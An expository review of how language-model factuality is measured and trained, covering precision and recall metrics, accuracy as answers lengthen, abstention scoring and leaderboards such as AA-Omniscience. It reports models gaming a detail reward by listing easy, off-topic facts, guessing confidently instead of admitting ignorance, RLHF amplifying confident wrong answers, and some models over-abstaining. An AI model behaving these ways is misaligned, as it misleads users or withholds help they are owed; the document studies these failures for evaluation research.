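The long answer scores much higher than the short one at K = 64 and lower at K = 10, and the two tie at K = 12. Which answer is better therefore depends on whether the reader needs more than 12 facts, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

Training on precision alone makes a model too cautious, but training on F1@K with a high K can reward it for adding claims that are more likely to be false than true. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (S + U + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right is more than half the current F1@K. For the long answer at K = 64, that threshold is about 36%. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be right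 than the average claim already there.

The usual objection to F1@K is that K is arbitrary. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call a fixed target brittle. They note that evaluators have set it to the median number of claims produced by a group of models, so the standard for completeness depends on how much those models happened to write. VeriScore uses a similar constant, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that VeriScore's recall can exceed 1. They call the constant "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. Dejl and colleagues add that the score doesn't show which facts are missing.

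Dropping K doesn't solve the problem, because a raw count of supported claims sets no point at which an answer is long enough. The metric needs some number to represent how much the reader wants to know. The objection to K is strongest when the same value applies to every question, since a minor actor's biography and a history of the Second World War don't need the same number of facts. It is weaker if the evaluator chooses K for each type of question and checks whether the ranking stays the same with a different choice.

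A more serious problem is that S counts any true claim. An answer to the drug question could reach K with correct facts about the manufacturer and still omit the second trial.

### What happens to accuracy as answers get longer

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, changing only the length in the request. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and then, if Wikipedia didn't support it, against Google results. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

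They tested three possible explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, they planted an error in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The planted errors cut the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). A claim that followed a false claim was slightly more likely to be false itself, but the effect had disappeared by the next claim.

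Models don't seem to become less accurate simply because they have already written a lot. Zhao and colleagues asked for a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on another topic that ranged from about 100 to 500 words. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however long the earlier section was.

The remaining explanation, which they call "facts exhaustion", is that the model uses up the facts it knows well and moves on to ones it knows less well. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more mistakes than 200 words on each of two topics. They found this for every pair of topics, with gaps in precision of 2 to 3 points. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% for the long single-topic texts and 88.3% for the split ones. In one case, a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru said that he became a chief justice in 2009, a mistake that the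 100-word version didn't make.

This is good evidence about the cause, although it comes from one model, which newer ones have since replaced. The size of the decline is less certain. The automatic checker's verdicts differed from those of human checkers on about 11% of claims, which is more than the whole drop. If the checker is worse at finding support for obscure facts, and longer biographies contain more of them, the measured decline would be larger than the real one.

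Even taken at face value, the decline is mild. If the number of claims per word stayed constant, the 500-word biographies contained about 4.8 times as many true claims as the 100-word ones and 8.6 times as many false ones. About 89.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were true, but the added text lowered the precision score because the 100-word biographies were 94.5% accurate.

Length can also distort comparisons of faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) asked for one-sentence answers in some of their tests. To check whether this was inflating the scores, they took 50 questions, kept the retrieved documents the same, and asked for a short answer, an answer of unspecified length and a detailed one.

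| Request | Average length (tokens) | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No length given | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The adjustment estimates how faithfulness changes with length across all 150 answers and removes that effect, which reverses the ranking. Levy and colleagues conclude that the short answers scored higher than the detailed ones because they were short, not because they used the documents better. A system that writes single sentences can therefore appear better grounded than one that writes paragraphs.

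The adjusted figures need some care because the request largely determined the length, so adjusting for length means guessing how faithful a long answer to the "short sentence" request would have been. The unadjusted score is already a share of the claims made, and regardless of the adjustment, about 36% of the claims in the detailed answers had no support in the documents. Some of those claims may have been true, because the test compared them only with the documents. Brevity didn't always help, since the shortest answers scored slightly below those with no set length.

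### Deciding which missing facts matter

Matching words is an unreliable way to check whether an answer contains the facts on a reference list. In an example from Ardestani and colleagues, the question is which directors influenced European cinema, and the list includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman. Word matching can miss an answer that calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and can wrongly credit one that names Bergman's son, who has the same surname. Ardestani and colleagues therefore use word overlap and similarity of meaning only to find possible matches, then use a language model to check whether each match states the listed fact.

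A completeness score also depends on how many facts the answer is checked against. Dejl and colleagues asked models to answer 500 questions from a Reddit forum using three web pages for each question, then scored the completeness of the answers in two ways. One method turned the web pages into detailed questions and checked whether each answer covered them, while the other had a language model list the covered and missing facts directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the most complete answers by both methods, but it scored 0.71 by the first and 0.83 by the second. They think the first method gave lower scores because it divided the pages into more facts. They also warn that if a web page contains misinformation, a model can lose marks for leaving it out.

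Jafari and colleagues deal with the problem of unequal facts by weighting them. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts, and have a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

*importance* = α × relevance + β × salience

*weighted recall* = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all the facts

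In their main version, α and β are both 1. Suppose the list for the drug question has five facts. The results of the two trials get 5 for both ratings, so each has an importance of 2. Three background details get 2 for both ratings, so each has an importance of 0.5. An answer that leaves out only the unfavourable trial covers four of the five facts, so its ordinary recall is 0.80, but its weighted recall is 3.5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.64. The weighting makes the omission more visible, but someone still has to check which fact is missing to see that the answer was one-sided.

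Jafari and colleagues tested six models, mostly small or old, on biographies, factual questions from the LongFact set, and a mix of other requests. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. The researchers also conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

Jafari and colleagues' absolute scores are hard to interpret. They measured a precision of 8.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies, while Chen and colleagues measured 25.9% on what appears to be the same set of names. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if the documents they had retrieved supported it, so gaps in those documents may explain much of the difference.

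On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o mini made about five. Gemini covered only slightly more of the listed facts (44.4%, compared with 42.6%), and a smaller share of its claims had support (28.6%, compared with 38.6%). Completeness depends on choosing the right facts, and writing more is an inefficient way to include them.

### A test with a complete list of facts

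Recall is hard to measure in most subjects because nobody can list every relevant fact. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 timing data. A model receives data about a race and has to explain a team's decision, such as an undercut (stopping for fresh tyres before a rival does to gain time). For an undercut, the facts to cover are the laps on which the two drivers stopped, what the move was, whether it worked and how much time it gained. Software derives all of these from the data, so recall has an exact denominator. Precision here measures faithfulness to the data.

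Santillana tested six models in English, Spanish and Portuguese on a sample of 207 decisions. These are the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
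| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok had the highest precision but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1. Santillana makes this reversal the main finding, but Grok's precision was only 0.001 above the next model's and its F1 only 0.009 below, so a slightly different sample could have changed both rankings. The result for Claude is much clearer. It ranked last on precision but had by far the highest recall, with precision 7 points lower than Grok's and recall 38 points higher.

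The effect is weaker in English, where Claude had the highest precision and came second by F1. Grok came first by F1, with the second-highest precision and the highest recall. The results were similar in Spanish, where the most precise model also came second by F1.

Asking the models for more complete answers did not raise their mean recall. Santillana tested this in English on five of the models, with a prompt that told them to state every fact the data supported and listed the kinds of facts to include. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, mostly because Grok dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. The mean for the other four barely changed, from about 0.55 to 0.52, and two of them improved.

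Grok's drop to a third of its coverage when told to cover everything may reflect a real problem with the prompt or a fault in the scoring. Santillana warns that the program that extracts claims can silently record zero when it hits a usage limit, and that this once reversed a ranking until a second run corrected it. The paper does not link that fault to Grok's result. The safest conclusion is that asking for full coverage did not raise mean recall in this test, though better prompts might still help.

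The study is a single-author preprint that used no human graders. About a third of the English questions are missing for Grok and DeepSeek because the hosting service's content filter blocked them. Santillana did check the scores using a different company's model as a second claim extractor, and the systems ranked in the same order. A smaller reversal also appeared in weather forecasts, where there are fewer facts to omit.

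### Training a model on both

If precision alone is a poor target, one option is to train a model on a score that includes the other things a reader wants. Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model writes four answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score, or reward, is:

*reward* = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

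F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to factual precision. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and penalizes very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 0.5 while ten correct claims score 0.91.

The second term rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each new fact worth less than the one before, so going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds much more than going from 40 to 50. For the third term, a model judge compares the answer with one from a reference model to check relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

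The weights affect which of the two answers in the F1@K example scores higher. The first term gives the short answer 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, and the long one 40 ÷ 49, or 0.82. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds 0.02 to the short answer's score and 0.04 to the long one's, so the short answer still scores higher. With λ at 0.1, it adds 0.24 and 0.37, and the long answer scores higher, by 1.19 to 1.15. If λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, the long answer can score higher only if it beats the reference answer and the short one doesn't, and then only by 0.92 to 0.91.

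Chen and colleagues trained versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of questions. The win rate measures rated helpfulness: it is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
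| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, though such a model might be expected to write very little. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped, since it gives 30 correct claims a slightly higher reward than 10. The win rate still fell to 43.5%, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail further raised precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, as the model had learned to add general statements, which are easy to get right.

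Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. F1@K would have scored this answer highly too.

Replacing the detail reward with the relevance check brought precision to 68.1% and the win rate against the original model to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which has λ set to 0 and no explicit reward for detail, as their main model. It makes more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones.

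Simpler training methods did run into the expected trade-off. Before the reward training, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. The most precise answer is often among the shorter ones, so training on it also teaches the model to write shorter answers. They also tried a related method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, using only pairs in which both answers were similar in length. The resulting model kept its detail and reached 67.8% precision, but its win rate was 37.8%.

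The same problem arises in training for faithfulness to documents. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), some rewards led Llama models to copy more sentences from the source. Adding a penalty for copying made them write shorter answers instead, at 56% to 89% of the original length. The paper's proposed method, authored-sentence credit, improved faithfulness with less copying, fewer empty sentences and fewer refusals. It also made answers longer on every set of questions held back from training.

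### How much of the trade-off is forced

Some of the conflict is unavoidable when a model answers from memory. It knows some facts better than others, so once it has stated those it is nearly sure of, adding more lowers its average accuracy. How much it should add depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a true claim does the reader g units of good and a false one does c units of harm, a claim is worth adding when its probability of being true is above c ÷ (g + c). If an error does as much harm as a true fact does good, this threshold is 50%, and GPT-4o's 500-word biographies are clearly better than its 100-word ones. If an error does as much harm as nine true facts do good, the threshold is 90%, and the extra 400 words, which are roughly 89.5% accurate, are not quite worth adding.

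Many systems are far from this limit, though. A system is on the Pareto front if no other system beats it on one property without doing worse on another. Llama-3.1-8B wasn't on that front before Chen and colleagues trained it, because training improved its precision, number of supported claims and win rate together. They also found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was less precise than the older DeepSeek-V3 (44.7%, compared with 55.0%) and also made fewer supported claims (27.0, compared with 30.7).

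A short answer can be both accurate and complete, with almost no trade-off, when the input contains the facts and the model has learned which ones to include. Santillana trained small open models on software-written Formula 1 explanations designed to state the key facts. On a season left out of training, the models reached a precision of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.97 with fewer than six claims per answer. They had learned to reproduce a template, as Santillana acknowledges, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle a new kind of question.

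For open questions, the evidence is weaker. Chen and colleagues counted supported claims, which doesn't measure completeness, because a true fact about immigration law raises the count for an answer about Leon Wildes without giving any information about him. They had no list of the facts each answer should contain and no human graders. Their results show that training can make a model more accurate without making its answers shorter or less popular with a judge, but not how many important facts the model still leaves out.

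## Answering against admitting ignorance

A model that is unsure of one fact in a long answer can leave that fact out. When the user asks for a single fact, leaving it out means giving no answer. Whether abstaining is better than guessing depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Some scores reward abstention too much. *TruthfulQA*, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, tests models on questions that invite common misconceptions. The reply "I have no comment" counts as fully truthful because it makes no false claim, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always giving it. The test therefore scores informativeness separately.

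Most tests of knowledge have the opposite fault. They report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model is asked for a date, and its best guess is 5% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this kind of grading, a model's best guess scores higher on average than abstaining, however low its confidence.

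Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model judge score answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide may put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims. They argue that training models to do well on such tests trains them to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

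The proof identifies the best strategy for taking a test, but it doesn't show that tests cause models to guess. DeepSeek-V3 may have learned that guessing earns higher scores, or it may have been unable to tell that it didn't know the date. Changing the grading would help directly with the first problem and only indirectly with the second.

### Why some facts stay out of reach

Kalai and colleagues also explain why there will always be questions a model should decline. Some facts have no pattern behind them, so a model can know them only if it has read them. Birthdays are like this. For a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training, they prove a lower limit on false answers about such facts:

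*error rate* ≥ *share of facts seen exactly once in training* − *miscalibration* − *small corrections*

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. This is based on Alan Turing's idea that a sample in which many items turn up only once has probably missed many others. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

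The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Among birthdays it has never seen, a classifier can't separate the true ones from the false ones. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

A model can avoid the limit by being miscalibrated. A model is well calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a 30% probability turn out to be true about 30% of the time. Base models tend to be well calibrated because their training rewards them for matching how often things occur in the text. A model that never makes a mistake has to depart from those frequencies. Kalai and colleagues describe an easy way to build one, which is to give a program a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and have it respond "I don't know" to any question it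 can't answer with them. This program would be perfectly truthful but, for most purposes, very incomplete.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

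*expected score* = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
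| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) This is the same rule as for adding a claim to a long answer, where the probability had to be above *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*). Here *g*, the benefit of a right answer, is 1 point.

India's JEE entrance exam, older versions of the American SAT and specialised hallucination tests have all penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, to do the same, because a few specialised tests can't outweigh many that reward guessing. They also want to tell the model the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best under a small penalty, and one that often abstains scores best under a large penalty. If it is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it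 answers.

One objection is that nobody knows the right threshold. A wrong birthday in a pub quiz does less harm than a wrong drug dose, and a benchmark's designers can't anticipate every use. Kalai and colleagues reply that the threshold can be arbitrary, or even random, because the test is whether the model adapts to it. That is a good reply for a general benchmark, but a hospital choosing between two models still has to decide how heavily to penalize a mistake.

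They concede a second objection, that the scheme penalizes all mistakes equally, so a date that is off by a day loses as many points as one that is off by a century. The scheme also leaves out many of the possible responses between answering and abstaining. A model that can't reliably give Kalai's exact birthday could say that it is in autumn, which is true and of some use, or hedge its wording.

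Giving models a search tool reduces the number of questions they have to decline, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Whether models can tell what they know

A more serious objection is that a threshold works only if the model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. In OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards some outputs over others.

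The scoring penalizes poor calibration rather than assuming that models are well calibrated. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a set of answers but gets only 70% of them right. With a threshold of 0.9, it will answer and lose an average of 2 points per question. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize this overconfidence.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right 60% of the time and 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so any confidence threshold makes it answer every question or none.

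*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests how 25 models handle subjects they may not know. It picks subjects at random from Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. It sorts the responses into abstentions, responses that broadly match the subject's Wikipedia description ("aligned") and responses that don't ("hallucinated"). It then checks the three facts in the aligned responses.

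Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave aligned responses 38.8% of the time, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that their knowledge is equally broad. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and Gemma on 2.5%. Among the questions they answered, the hallucination rates were 43.6% and 60.2%. Llama's knowledge may be slightly broader than Gemma's, since it might have answered correctly on some of the subjects it declined.

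Abstaining often is not the same as abstaining on the right questions:

| Model | Abstained | Hallucinated, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 37.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

The small open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer more than half the questions and still failed to describe the right subject in half of those it answered. GPT-5 mini was about as reliable as GPT-5 when it answered, but it answered far fewer questions. A less knowledgeable model can therefore match a more knowledgeable one on reliability if it abstains on the right questions, though it will give users fewer answers. These figures are approximate because the software's sorting matched human judgement only 79% of the time.

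Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining on half of all questions makes a model much less useful. They suggest that a model should at least tell the user where to find the answer. If a user asks about an obscure painting, naming the museum that owns it would be more helpful than a bare refusal.

### The AA-Omniscience index

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models must answer from memory. The instructions say that the model should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is vaguer than the explicit threshold Kalai and colleagues recommend.

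The scoring builds on SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions by Jason Wei and colleagues, who suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and report two main figures besides accuracy:

*index* = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

*hallucination rate* = incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct)

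An answer that is true but not precise enough counts as partially correct. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8. A response of "25" gets no more credit on the index than "I don't know".

At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but add that no model came close to abstaining on every question, as even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of them.

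That fourth place makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because saying nothing would then have been better than the answers of the models that scored below zero. But the index does not measure knowledge.

The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong (26% of the remaining 84%), which is more than it got right.

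The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. If it then learns to correctly answer ten of the questions it abstained on, its rate becomes 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it makes no new mistakes.

### How the cost of a mistake changes the ranking

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the AA-Omniscience test in April 2026, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for that month gives index scores of 20 for GPT-5.5, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

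These figures are enough to work out how often each model was right and wrong. GPT-5.5 failed to give a correct answer to 43% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. Its index should therefore be 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the published figure. For Claude Opus 4.7, the accuracy *a* has to satisfy *a* − 0.36 × (1 − *a*) = 0.26, which gives about 46% right and 20% wrong. The same method gives about 55% right and 22% wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

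The table below shows the three models' scores under different penalties for a wrong answer, calculated from unrounded figures. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.65 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 57 | 33 | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 55 | 41 | 33 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 46 | 33 | 26 | −13 |

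GPT-5.5 and Claude tie when 57 − 37*k* = 46 − 20*k*, which gives a penalty *k* of 11 ÷ 17, or about 0.65, and a threshold of about 39%. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for someone who would want an answer that is 30% likely to be right, perhaps because it is easy to check, while Claude is better for someone who wants only answers that are more than 50% likely to be right.

Including Gemini makes the choice easier, because it scores higher than GPT-5.5 once the penalty for a wrong answer passes about 0.1, and higher than Claude at every penalty where either does better than never answering. At a penalty of 3, all three do worse than never answering. But the questions are deliberately hard, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday use, and the models might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the penalty.

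By September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 44, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that answered 5 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly, and abstained on the other 94, would have a rate of about 1%. Like the truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, the rate needs to be read alongside a measure of how many questions the model answers.

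The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. This time a leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the best overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an overall score of 46.

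By these figures, Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a right one, and Carbon scores higher if it is more. The trade-off between the top models therefore remains, but is much less severe for a cautious user than it was in spring. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to 90% confidence, Carbon would still score about 18, while all three spring models would have scored far below zero on the older test.

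Artificial Analysis has also partly done what Kalai and colleagues asked for, by counting hallucination in its main ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the overall Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. Unfortunately, the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it can rise even when the model gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model has GPT-5.5's spring figures of 57 right, 37 wrong and 6 abstentions per 100 questions. If it learned the answer to one question it had declined, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, adding 0.10 to the overall index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 86.0% to 88.1%, subtracting the same amount. Using the share of all questions answered wrongly would avoid this problem.

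### Paying for abstention in training

The same arithmetic applies when developers reward a model during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *r* and a wrong answer costs *k*. Answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* is greater than *r*, which means:

*p* > (*r* + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

A reward of 0.1 for abstaining, with no penalty for a wrong answer, sets the confidence threshold for answering at 10%. This discourages wild guesses, such as a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but answering at 15% confidence still earns more on average than abstaining. On multiple-choice questions with four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that maximizes its reward would never abstain. To set the threshold at 50%, a developer could give 0.5 for abstaining, or give 0 for abstaining and subtract 1 point for a wrong answer.

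Part of Chen and colleagues' reward for long answers is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. A refusal makes no claims, so it scores 0 on this part, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. Unless another part of the reward favours refusing, the model can't score lower by answering than by refusing.

If training rewards admitting ignorance too much, a model can learn to decline questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40% of its training questions right but is equally unsure of them all. If answering scores better than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, it will score highest by declining every question.

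Benchmarks that give credit for abstention must set the amount with similar care. On KGHaluBench, an abstention earns one point out of three. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9% and Gemma-2-9B scored 19.5%. Almost all of that gap comes from abstention credit, which added about 10 percentage points to Llama's score and 1 to Gemma's. Before the benchmark's adjustment for difficulty, a model that always abstained would score 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models. Users may also dislike a model that abstains often, which a later section covers.

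A model can abstain more without losing many right answers. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy was 56%, so it was wrong on about 39% of the questions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was wrong on 22% and right on 55%. These figures don't show how Google reduced the wrong answers, and the newer model may have known things the older one didn't. But if their knowledge was about the same, nearly all the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro held back would have been wrong.

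## What users prefer against what is true

A model that correctly says "I don't know" may still disappoint the person who asked. If developers train the model on people's ratings, it can learn to say this less often. Such training can also strengthen any trait that people like for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a confident tone, agreement with the user or greater length.

### From ratings to behaviour

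Developers usually collect ratings by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. People can't compare every answer a model writes during training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

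*probability of preferring A* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r* of A − *r* of B))

The developers then adjust the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty, β, keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

*old probability* × e^(*r* ÷ β)

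Under these formulas, a modest bias in the ratings can become a large one in the model. Suppose a model doesn't know a date, and gives a confident wrong answer half the time and a hedged one the other half. Raters prefer the confident answer 70% of the time, so the scores differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.25, the trained model gives the confident wrong answer 97% of the time. This can happen even if raters don't like false answers, as long as they miss the mistake.

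DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human ratings leaves models indifferent to truth because it rewards the impression an answer makes. That goes too far, since raters do mark down the errors they notice, but how much this helps depends on how many they notice.

### How a confident tone hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how different errors affect people's ratings of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts for overall quality by their own standards. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it too, but much less.

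This fits the worry that users penalise abstention, but a refusal in this study meant a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." A reply that admitted a gap and then offered something useful might have scored better.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

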